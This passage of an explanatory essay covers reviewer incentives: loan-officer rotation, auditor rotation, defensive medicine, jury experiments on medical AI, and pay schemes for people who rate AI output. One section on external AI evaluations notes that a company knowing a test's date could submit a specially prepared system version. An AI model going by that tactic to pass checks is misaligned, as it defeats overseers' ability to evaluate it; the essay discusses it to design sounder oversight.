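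Reviewers might also be honest in some of their work and not in the rest, as the audit firms were. If an employer back-checks ratings of tax advice but not of payroll advice, the same people may rate the tax advice candidly and give payroll ratings that protect themselves. All the work has to carry some risk of a back-check, though the number of checks can stay small.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

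*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a large multinational bank that lent to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each borrower had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the risk every month that the borrower wouldn't repay, with 1 as the lowest risk. A bad rating was therefore also evidence against her earlier recommendation.

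The bank's rules recommended that an officer stay with a borrower for no more than three years. Hertzberg and colleagues used this rule to separate the effect of rotation from the effects of other reasons for changing officers. The bank often moved troubled borrowers to a specialist, so comparing ratings before and after every change would have been misleading. But the third anniversary depended only on when the officer and borrower had started working together. The monthly chance of reassignment stayed below 5% for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15% in the three months before the anniversary.

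The researchers also compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same company in the same month. If a company's business got worse, all its banks could see that, so a change in only this bank's rating pointed to a change in what the officer was willing to report.

At the end of an officer's first year with a borrower, companies rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than companies rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, this gap had shrunk to zero because officers were giving good ratings to companies that later defaulted. As the third anniversary approached, officers downgraded more companies and the gap rose to 28 points.

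Officers who ended up staying with their borrowers showed the same improvement before the anniversary, so the ratings changed because officers expected a successor. Ratings that a computer produced from financial statements and repayment records showed no such pattern, so borrowers had probably not just become easier to judge.

These figures come from the 2008 working paper. The abstract of the published article, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), reports effects in the same direction but gives no magnitudes. According to the abstract, officers who expect rotation report more accurately and give more bad news, and the bank's lending responds more to their reports.

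### Why confession was cheaper than discovery

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of career concerns. In the model, bad news about a loan suggests that the officer lent badly, but reporting it shows that she can spot trouble. If the first effect is stronger, she prefers to stay quiet.

In a simplified version of their model, half of all officers are able. An able officer's loans are sound 80% of the time, and a less able officer's 20%. When a loan is bad, an able officer notices 75% of the time, and a less able one 25%. If an officer reports a bad loan, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is able falls from 50% to 43%. If nobody else will ever look at the loan, hiding the problem keeps that estimate at about 50%, so she hides it.

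Now suppose a successor will take over and has an even chance of noticing the problem. The successor did not make the loan, so she loses nothing by reporting it. If she reports it, the bank concludes that the first officer both lent badly and failed to notice, and its estimate of the chance that the first officer is capable drops to 8%. If the successor finds nothing, that estimate rises to 62%. The estimate will average 35% if the first officer stays silent and will be 43% if she confesses, so she now reports the loan herself.

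The bank's treatment of its officers fits this account. The researchers measured an officer's standing by the size of her later portfolio. An officer who downgraded a company in her third year with it went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. New officers who downgraded a company within six months of taking over saw no such reduction. When a successor made the downgrade, the previous officer's portfolio shrank by more than if she had made it herself. The working paper puts the difference at two to four times in its introduction but four to five times in its results. Successors rarely had anything to expose, since officers made about ten times as many downgrades in the months before the anniversary as successors did in the months after it.

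Unlike younger officers, those in the oldest quarter (over 38 in 2000) did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and bad news had little effect on their later portfolios. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that the bank already knew how good these officers were. This finding is some evidence against applying Lukyanov and Vlasova's model to this bank, because the model assumes that established experts lose more from a visible failure. However, age is only a rough guide to reputation, and the bank may have given older officers different borrowers.

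### What a successor would have to look for

In the tax example, rotation helped by making blame harder to trace. At the Argentine bank, it raised the chance that hidden problems would come to light. A firm cannot rely on both effects, because if it loses track of who approved a claim, that person faces no consequences when a successor finds a problem with it.

The officers' distortion was also the opposite of the accountant's. Their ratings were too favorable, and rotation made them report more bad news. A cautious accountant's hidden mistakes are the valid deductions that nobody claimed. A successor might find them in the client's records, but only if the firm asked her to look. The firm would have to weigh missed deductions as heavily as bad claims when it compares the two accountants' work. If successors searched only for overly bold claims, rotation would give accountants another reason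 to leave deductions out.

Honesty at the bank was also temporary, as ratings lost their value in the second year and regained it in the third. The threat of rotation worked even on officers who stayed, so Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that random rotation could give the same incentive at a lower cost. But ratings were uninformative in months when an officer already had a small chance of losing the borrower. If the monthly chance had to stay at 15%, the average relationship would last less than seven months, barely enough time for an accountant to get to know a client. Random back-checks might give much of the same incentive without moving anybody.

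### Rotation when nobody can check the work

A successor can expose hidden problems only if she can find evidence of them. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied 43,771 crop loans from 14 rural branches of an Indian bank between 2005 and 2012. The borrowers were small farmers with no financial reports or tax returns, so there was little evidence for a successor to find. The branch manager met each borrower in person and judged such things as honesty, family support and plans for the coming season.

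Managers moved after about three years, and each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months. A manager who made a loan near the end of a posting knew that someone else would be in charge when it came due. If the farmer failed to pay, the bank could not tell whether the first manager had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan.

Loans made in the last six months of a manager's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The increase was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. A loan counted as a default if the farmer missed the due date, which happened with 63% of all the loans. Many farmers paid later, and weak enforcement and political pressure made late payment common.

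Bhowal and colleagues conclude that managers put less effort into loans they expected to hand over. Loans that were due to change hands did worse even when the manager unexpectedly stayed, so the loss of a manager who knew the borrower doesn't fully explain the result. Among loans that did change hands, those from managers who left on schedule defaulted more than those from managers the bank moved early, who had less opportunity to plan around their departure.

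The second manager may also have neglected the loans, since default rates rose with the time a loan spent under that manager. The researchers treat this as suggestive because they could not separate the effects of poor borrower selection from those of poor supervision afterwards.

The bank's one reliable piece of evidence about some farmers was whether they had repaid earlier loans. Managers near the end of a posting were less likely to lend to past defaulters. They thus paid more attention to information a successor could check, even as they became less careful about the rest. This makes the study easier to reconcile with the Argentine one, where officers kept documents on each company and other banks published their own ratings.

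A loan officer's familiarity with borrowers also has some value. Drexler and Schoar (2011), in *Does Soft Information Matters?*, found that when a loan officer was unexpectedly absent, for example through illness, her existing borrowers became 15% more likely to miss a payment or fall behind. They were also less likely to take a new loan from the bank and more likely to get one elsewhere. Bhowal and colleagues found no sign that lost relationships explained their results, so the importance of familiarity may differ between banks.

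An accounting firm that rotates reviewers could get results closer to the Indian bank's than to the Argentine bank's. Suppose reviewers move every three years and a tax dispute takes four. Any dispute over an approval would then end after the reviewer had left, whereas at the Indian bank only loans from the later part of a posting outlasted the officer's stay. If the reviewer didn't write down the reasons for an approval, the successor can't tell whether the dispute went badly because the reviewer was careless or for other reasons.

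The firm can reduce this problem by requiring the reviewer, at the time of approval, to record a forecast of the claim's success, the documents that support the claim, and the strongest objection to it. The forecast would stay on the reviewer's record after the move, and the successor could check the documents. But reviewers might give too much weight to whatever they have to record. The Indian managers did something similar when they screened out past defaulters but still made worse loans.

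### Rotation of financial auditors

Financial auditors face the same conflict as the auditors in Gujarat, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues note that when the United States reformed auditing in 2002, three former heads of its financial markets regulator supported mandatory auditor rotation. Congress did not adopt it, but the resulting law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requires the individual partners who lead audits to rotate. France, Germany and Italy introduced similar rules for partners, and the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P began rotating their analysts. Hertzberg and colleagues wrote in 2008 that such policies were widely used but that no empirical evidence yet showed they improved incentives.

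Their own study suggests why rotating partners might achieve less than rotating loan officers. The new loan officer had no stake in the old one's mistakes, but a new partner belongs to the same audit firm as the old one. That firm wants to keep the client and avoid liability for its earlier audits, so she may prefer to correct an error quietly. A partner from another firm would have less reason to protect her predecessor but would also know less about the client.

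Changing the audit firm leaves the client's power in place if the client picks the replacement. Audit firms rotated under Gujarat's three-year limit, but the false reports continued. The limit may have had some effect, since Duflo and colleagues never compared it with a system that had no limit, but it was nowhere near enough.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies pay one agency to rate them, and investors pay the other. The ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business to lose. Rotating the analysts inside that agency would not change where its revenue comes from.

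### What rules for AI auditors have to settle

An AI company that hires an outside evaluator to test a system before release can be in the same position as a plant in Gujarat. A law or voluntary pledge may call the evaluation independent and still let the company choose the evaluator, negotiate the fee and decide whether to rehire them. The evidence from Gujarat suggests checking who holds each of these powers under such rules, because the old system there already had certification, professional standards and the threat of penalties.

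Even if a public fund pays an AI evaluator, the company can hold a power similar to dismissal, because the evaluator needs access to its system and often to its staff and records. The company can make a critical evaluator's work difficult by delaying or limiting that access, a problem Gujarat's auditors rarely faced. A rule would have to guarantee access and penalize companies that refuse it. Gujarat threatened to close plants that submitted no audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

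Random assignment works best with a large pool. In Gujarat, more than thirty audit firms took part, and hundreds of plants needed audits. If only a handful of organisations can test an advanced AI system, even random assignment will send each one to the same few companies repeatedly, and it may hope for consulting work or jobs from them. The regulator could bar evaluators from other paid work for the companies they might test, though this would shrink the pool further and raise the fee needed to keep good people in it.

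The fee has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the standard price of an audit was too low to pay for proper measurement, and competition kept it low because the plants wanted favourable reports. If AI companies choose the cheapest acceptable evaluator, they may get a short list of easy tests. A fixed fee, funded by a levy on all developers, would stop them from bargaining over the price, but someone would still need to specify how much testing the fee must cover.

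Back-checks of AI evaluators would need to cover a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. If each false report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files ten of them has about an 11% chance of escaping every check. An AI evaluator may write two major reports a year, and if both were misleading, the chance of escaping would be 64%. With so few reports, a regulator might have to repeat part of every evaluation. It could do so cheaply for tests that run automatically, as long as the company keeps the exact version of the system that the evaluator tested.

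Repeating a test can show whether the evaluator reported the scores truthfully, but not whether a system with those scores is safe enough to release, which is a judgment, like the accountant's view of a deduction. Paying evaluators for accuracy therefore suits the measurements better than the judgment about safety. To assess that judgment, a regulator could combine scored forecasts with review by people who don't know the outcome, as an accounting firm might.

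Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor would come, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI company that knows the date and content of a test could likewise submit a specially prepared version of its system. The colleges in Gujarat arrived unannounced, and an AI evaluator could do the equivalent by testing the version that customers use, through ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise.

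Rotation could help if the new evaluator receives the old one's full results, can rerun the tests, and reports to somebody other than the company. She would be in the position of the new loan officer in Argentina. If the old evaluator left only an overall verdict and some impressions from meetings, the situation would be more like that of the Indian crop loans. An evaluator near the end of a contract would have little reason to investigate a risk that might appear only after she leaves. A short overlap between evaluators could preserve some knowledge of the company but would also let them agree on what to report.

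Some evaluators may work inside a company for months instead of visiting it. They can see more, including decisions that never reach a written report, but they may also come to share the staff's view of the risks. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better incentives can overcome a good deal of bias, since the same audit firms became more truthful under the new arrangement. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who work alongside developers every day.

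An evaluator freed from the company's control still answers to somebody else. If a regulator could withdraw an evaluator's licence for missing a danger but never reacted to false alarms, the evaluator would protect itself best by warning against every release, and its warnings would no longer help anyone tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Gujarat's accuracy measure counted readings that were too high as well as those that were too low. A regulator of AI evaluators would also need to count false alarms, which is difficult when a warning stops the release that would have shown whether the warning was right.

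## How lawsuits and blame change professional judgment

Patients may sue a doctor over a missed cancer, but they rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. A similar imbalance could lead an AI evaluator to warn against every release. *Defensive medicine* is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to avoid lawsuits. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* divides it into assurance practices, such as ordering extra tests for low-risk patients, and avoidance practices, such as not performing risky procedures on sicker patients.

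Doctors can often protect themselves from blame by doing more, so an AI system trained on their ratings might learn to recommend too many scans.

### What doctors report and what they do when patients cannot sue

In the best-known survey, 93% of 824 physicians said they practised defensive medicine. According to *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, they were high-risk specialists in Pennsylvania, though writers often quote the figure as if it applied to American doctors in general. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of US neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes, and about two-thirds said the same of laboratory tests and of consulting other doctors.

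These are percentages of doctors, not treatments, so a surgeon who orders one needless scan a year counts as much as one who orders one a day. Estimates based on spending are much lower. *Defensive Medicine*, a clinical review, puts the purely defensive share of inpatient costs at 2.9%, with another 10.1% partly defensive.

Surveys also can't show what doctors would do if nobody could sue them. The US military health system allows a close comparison. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can sue over care at a civilian one. Retirees and family members can sue in either case. The economists Frakes and Gruber (2019), in an article also called *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate the effect of liability.

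Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so comparing only their active-duty patients would not isolate the effect of immunity. Suppose these patients received 8% less care at military hospitals than at civilian ones, and family members received 3% less. Family members can sue in both places, so their 3% must come from other differences between the hospitals. The remaining 5 percentage points would be the effect of immunity.

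The estimated effect of letting patients sue was about 5% of inpatient spending. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013.

Frakes and Gruber also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals, which sent many local patients to civilian ones. Active-duty patients who moved gained the right to sue, which family members already had. After a closure, treatment of active-duty patients in the area became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients, even though only some active-duty patients had changed hospitals.

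The 5% is approximate. Estimates in Frakes and Gruber's online appendix range from under 2% in one analysis of urgent conditions to almost 13% in one that includes patients of all ages. They found no measurable harm from the lighter treatment, but they don't regard this as conclusive. Fewer than 0.5% of patients died within 90 days, which makes any effect on mortality harder to detect. The results may not apply elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to be on salary and service members are healthier than most patients.

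The effect could be 5% even if nearly every doctor practises some defensive medicine. But doctors can also exaggerate in self-reports. Those who want limits on lawsuits have a reason to stress what lawsuits cost, and doctors may be more comfortable attributing an extra test to fear of being sued than to habit or income. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) cites an estimate, from a report on physicians' views, that 30% of US health spending is defensive, while most of the estimates in the clinical review are below 3%.

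The military study could also understate how much the threat of lawsuits changes care. Doctors learn what is normal in a profession where almost every patient can sue, and the neurosurgeon survey suggests that defensive scans for back pain are becoming standard practice. Once a scan is standard, a doctor may order it even for a soldier who cannot sue. Frakes and Gruber measured what happens when some patients cannot sue, not what medicine would look like if nobody ever could. An AI system trained on the ratings of doctors who are immune from lawsuits might still learn habits that began as protection against them.

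Comparisons between places are harder to interpret. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. But *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* describes the wider evidence as mixed, and even the direction of the effect depends on how researchers measure legal risk.

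Defensive care may at least protect the doctor from malpractice claims. The clinical review describes a study in which doctors whose hospital patients cost an average of $39,379 had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients cost an average of $19,725. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a doctor who sees those figures has a reason to spend more.

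A small average effect could still matter in AI training if fear of blame decides many close comparisons, always in the same direction.

An injured person can still be compensated when the professional is immune. US service members can now claim compensation for military malpractice, although the scheme does not let them sue (Congressional Research Service, *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*, 2023). An accounting firm could similarly compensate clients for bad advice without holding the payment against the accountant who approved it.

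### Officials who choose the second-best option

Many reviewers will never go to court, but nearly all have managers and colleagues. Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about *defensive decisions*, in which a manager chooses an option that protects the manager over the one that is best for the organisation. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component".

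The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. A manager's level in the hierarchy made little difference.

Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative because people tend to under-report such behaviour, and superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed the invitation on to their staff. But the figures could also be too high. Managers were told that defensive decisions are frequent before being asked about their own, and a decision can have a defensive component without being the wrong one. Only 298 of the 386 examples that managers supplied had anything to do with defensive decisions, and some of those are doubtful. One manager had kept a poor IT contractor and admitted that the team should have made the effort to find another, which sounds more like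 inertia than self-protection.

Artinger and colleagues suspect that some managers also used politics as a scapegoat. Managers mentioned politics in 14% of their explanations but in only 9% of their examples, and those whose work politicians directly influenced did not report significantly more defensive decisions than the rest. Doctors could likewise be using lawyers as scapegoats.

Unlike doctors, most of these managers did not see the law as an important cause. In 35% of the examples they were avoiding conflict with peers or subordinates, and in 19% they were giving in to superiors. One manager hired a weaker internal candidate because of pressure from superiors. Legal immunity would not have changed that decision. It might have changed if the manager's standing had not depended on agreeing with superiors, but that protection would help less when a manager dreads an argument with the team.

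In a survey, managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of a culprit, but the survey can't show whether the team's attitude caused the difference. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck et al., 2025) provides better evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when people felt unsafe taking risks in the team and the leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team, but had no added effect when the team was already safe. The managers' choices had no real consequences, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be when a career is at stake.

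### Mock juries and doctors who override AI

A professional who uses an AI system may have to explain in court why they did or didn't follow its advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that real negligence cases involving medical AI are still too rare to show how courts will respond. Researchers have therefore asked ordinary people to imagine being jurors.

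Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the first of these experiments in March 2020 (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg, or an unusual dose, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. The final sample was 1,356 people, after exclusions that were mostly for failing comprehension checks.

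Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

The table arranges the average ratings by the dose that the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
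|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020 a doctor scored 1.22 points higher for giving a dose the AI had recommended, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. Both advantages appeared again among Americans in 2023, which Tacconelli and colleagues describe as a successful replication, but they had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The AI's support added only about a third as much as before. Public attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two survey panels may have differed.

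When the AI recommends standard care, the doctor clearly faces less liability by following it. When it recommends something unusual, the doctor has little legal reason to prefer either choice. In 2020 American participants slightly favoured the doctor who accepted the unusual dose, but in 2023 the difference was too small to matter. Tobia and colleagues conclude that the law is unlikely to stop doctors from using medical AI and may even encourage them to use it.

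That conclusion is less reassuring about candid advice. A doctor who only has to decide whether to follow an unusual recommendation may be free to do what is best. But a doctor who rates the AI's recommendations has a reason to prefer the standard one, because American jurors judge accepting standard advice more favorably than any response to an unusual recommendation. If the unusual dose were better for a particular patient, such ratings would train the system not to suggest it. The pressure would be weaker if German physicians judged the case, since they thought accepting either recommendation was equally reasonable.

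A doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose jurors would find against 30% of doctors who harmed a patient by following standard AI advice and 60% of those who did so by overriding it. If following the advice harms 20% of patients and overriding it harms 12%, the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit is 6% after following and 7.2% after overriding. The doctor is then legally safer choosing the treatment that harms more patients. If overriding harmed only 8%, the doctor's chance of losing after overriding would be 4.8%, and the safer choice for the patient would also be safer for the doctor. Liability therefore distorts decisions more when the options carry similar risks of harm.

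The experiments have a hindsight problem. Every story ended badly, so the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Real juries would see a similar selection of cases, since a patient who was saved when a doctor overrode the AI has no reason to sue. But juries would also hear from expert witnesses, unlike the participants, and the results might differ for other illnesses. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though the verdict both sides expect affects the settlement.

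*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a legal commentary, points out that liability influences the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers who create them, as well as reviewers. A developer worried about lawsuits could make a system's advice more protective even if every reviewer were immune from liability.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

When a radiologist disagrees with an AI system, the record of that disagreement can be particularly damaging in a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors and read about two lawsuits, one over missed bleeding in the brain and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the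 AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

This penalty gives radiologists a reason to dislike weak warnings. Suppose a faint mark on a scan has a 2% chance of being a bleed, and the radiologist would dismiss it with or without a warning. If every missed bleed led to a trial, the radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit would be 1% without a warning and 1.5% with one. The radiologist could avoid most of this risk by ordering another test after every warning, at the patient's expense. Reviewers who usually dismiss weak warnings would therefore have more reason to rate them poorly than reviewers who follow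 them.

The candid tax draft has a similar drawback. Its warning that the tax office may object informs the client, but in a lawsuit it could also show that the accountant knew of the risk. An accountant might therefore prefer a system that never puts its doubts in writing, or one whose advice the firm doesn't keep. Liability then gives accountants a reason to avoid records of disagreement, which are needed to run back-checks and to judge the accountant's reasoning fairly.

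Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI makes mistakes. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results are wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein believes people otherwise assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. A developer that publishes honest error rates could therefore make it safer for reviewers to disagree with its system.

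The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the result and then with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% faulted the radiologist after a single look and 53% after two. The warning and the radiologist's decision were the same in both versions, so participants seem to have treated an independent first look as evidence of care. The extra look also takes more time, as Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026).

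A written first opinion would also give the developer a judgment that the AI had not influenced. But in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people who committed to a position before facing an audience tended to defend it. A radiologist who has already written "no bleeding" may find it harder to accept a warning from the AI.

Legal risk can affect reviewers even before a court rules. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that physicians interviewed about psychiatric care were already wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation.

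### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation has a different remedy, which protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of errors and hazards to NASA rather than to the FAA, so pilots do not have to confess to the regulator that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it adds a report to its public database.

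FAA rules bar the agency from punishing anyone on the basis of a report sent to NASA, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still record a violation that it learns of in another way, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This waiver of penalties does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger can still sue.

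Excluding accidents removes protection in the cases where people are most exposed. A reviewer with the same protection could safely report a bad tax claim they had approved if no one had lost money yet, but would have no protection once the client had paid a penalty. The military's immunity, by contrast, applies after a patient has been harmed and does not require the doctor to report anything. That makes it closer to the failure protection in Lukyanov and colleagues' model, and more likely to change the original advice than protected reporting, which mainly changes what people admit afterwards.

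The number of reports can't show how candid pilots are, because more reports might mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. The protection also matters most to pilots who think somebody noticed the mistake, so the reports may leave out errors that nobody saw. To measure candour, researchers would need an independent record of errors, such as flight data, to count how many of them pilots had reported. An accounting firm could likewise count how many of the errors found in back-checks its reviewers had already disclosed.

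Protected reports would probably also miss excessive caution. A pilot knows when they have strayed from an assigned altitude, but an accountant who leaves out a good deduction has broken no rule and may not see it as a mistake. The firm would therefore have to ask, and it could confidentially ask each reviewer which draft would serve the client better and which they would rather approve. Most of the German managers admitted to such a gap when the researchers guaranteed anonymity. The developer could then train the system on the answers to the first question. Those answers would need legal protection too, because a client's lawyer could otherwise use them to show that the accountant had known of a better option.

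## Experiments on the incentives of people who check AI output

Many reviewers of AI answers work through online platforms for an hourly rate or a fee per item. They are unlikely to face a lawsuit over a rating, but the company that hires them may score their work, and those who score poorly can lose a bonus or their next job. Their ratings therefore depend partly on how the company calculates that score.

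### Fixed answers and agreement

A company can mix in *gold questions*, items whose answers it has fixed in advance, and count how many a reviewer gets right. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), labelling systems often use gold questions to screen workers, weight their labels, and trigger bonuses or penalties. A company without fixed answers can instead reward reviewers for agreeing with others who rated the same items.

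Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other rewards conformity. Suppose a firm pays accountants $1 whenever the draft they choose matches the choice of a random colleague, and eight in ten colleagues choose the protective draft. An accountant who thinks the candid draft is better can expect 20 cents for choosing it and 80 cents for choosing the protective one. The quality of the advice doesn't affect either amount. Prendergast's yes-man problem is the same, except that workers are rewarded for agreeing with their boss instead of their colleagues.

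Gold questions avoid the problem only if the people who set the answers don't share the reviewers' bias. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) set its answers by majority vote among three trained fact-checkers. That is reasonable for facts people can look up. But three accountants who all fear the same lawsuit could choose the protective draft as the correct answer, and the firm would then mark candid reviewers as inaccurate.

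### Peer prediction

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can also reward those who don't read the answers. Suppose reviewers label AI answers "safe" or "unsafe", and two of them each label a random 90% of answers "safe" without reading them. They agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Now suppose 90% of the answers really are safe, and two other reviewers read them independently and are each right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of answers and both are wrong on 1%, so they also agree 82% of the time and earn no more than the two who didn't read.

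*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules meant to reward careful, honest work when nobody knows the right answers. In one version, the company pays two reviewers for how often their labels agree on the same AI answer, minus how often their labels for different AI answers agree. The pair who don't read agree 82% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn zero. The careful pair also agree on the same AI answer 82% of the time. Each of them says "safe" 82% of the time, so their labels for different AI answers agree 0.82² + 0.18² = 70.5% of the time, and they earn 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115 per AI answer.

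The rule pays only when both reviewers respond to something about the particular item, but they may be responding to their own risk of blame rather than to the client's interests. Suppose half of a firm's drafts could bring blame on whoever approves them, and the accountants reject exactly those. They always agree on the same draft and agree half the time across different drafts, so the firm pays each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose one accountant instead approves only the drafts that serve the client best. If half of all drafts do, and 70% of those could bring blame, this accountant agrees with colleagues on only 30% of drafts and earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

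The firm could instead compare each accountant's judgments with those of an outsider who has no stake in the outcome. If the outsider always judged the client's interest correctly, an accountant who rejected drafts out of fear would earn −0.2 and a candid one could earn 0.5. The firm would need outsiders for only a sample of drafts.

Reviewers can also agree because both copied an AI system. If an AI checker labels 90% of items "safe" and both reviewers repeat its labels, they agree on every item and on 82% of pairs of different items. Each earns the difference, 0.18, which is more than the 0.115 for careful reading. Yin and colleagues note that major labelling platforms now offer workflows in which an AI system suggests a label and a person corrects it.

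### An accuracy bonus for fact-checkers

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's answer when one's own judgment would have been better. An employer might try to prevent it by paying for accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested this approach with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

The participants checked sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Some had help from an AI checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, and people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and people working alone did better. The bonus results come from these 280 sentences.

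Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Unassisted participants averaged 67.3% accuracy without the bonus offer and 68.9% with it. Among participants who had help, accuracy was slightly lower with the offer. Chance could explain both differences. The offer didn't reduce over-reliance either. With or without it, people who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unassisted people on sentences the checker had misjudged.

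The bonus may have helped unassisted people judge harder sentences. On sentences that the checker had misjudged, which people also found harder, their accuracy was 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. If it held up, it would matter because a human check is most valuable where the AI system is wrong.

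Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the poor overall result, since participants who could earn the bonus seemed to spend longer on each sentence. The all-or-nothing bonus may still have been a poor incentive, because participants who were unlikely to reach the target may have seen little point in trying harder. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the target on six sentences but only an 11% chance on 36, about the average number in Jain and colleagues' parallel experiments.

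Hiding the checker's conclusions improved people's accuracy more than paying them did. People who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, 6 percentage points more than those without help, and they did no worse when the checker's verdict was wrong. This resembles the advice that Prendergast's boss should hide her opinion. But the benefit disappeared in a later round, when the participants had more practice. In that round, showing them everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

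### A bonus for working without the AI

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that over-reliance on AI can be a rational response to how people are paid. Suppose a person would be right 75% of the time and the AI system 70%. A correct answer pays 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes effort worth 1p. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2p on average, while solving the problem is worth 0.75 × 6 − 1 = 3.5p, so a rational person accepts the AI's answer even though it is less likely to be right.

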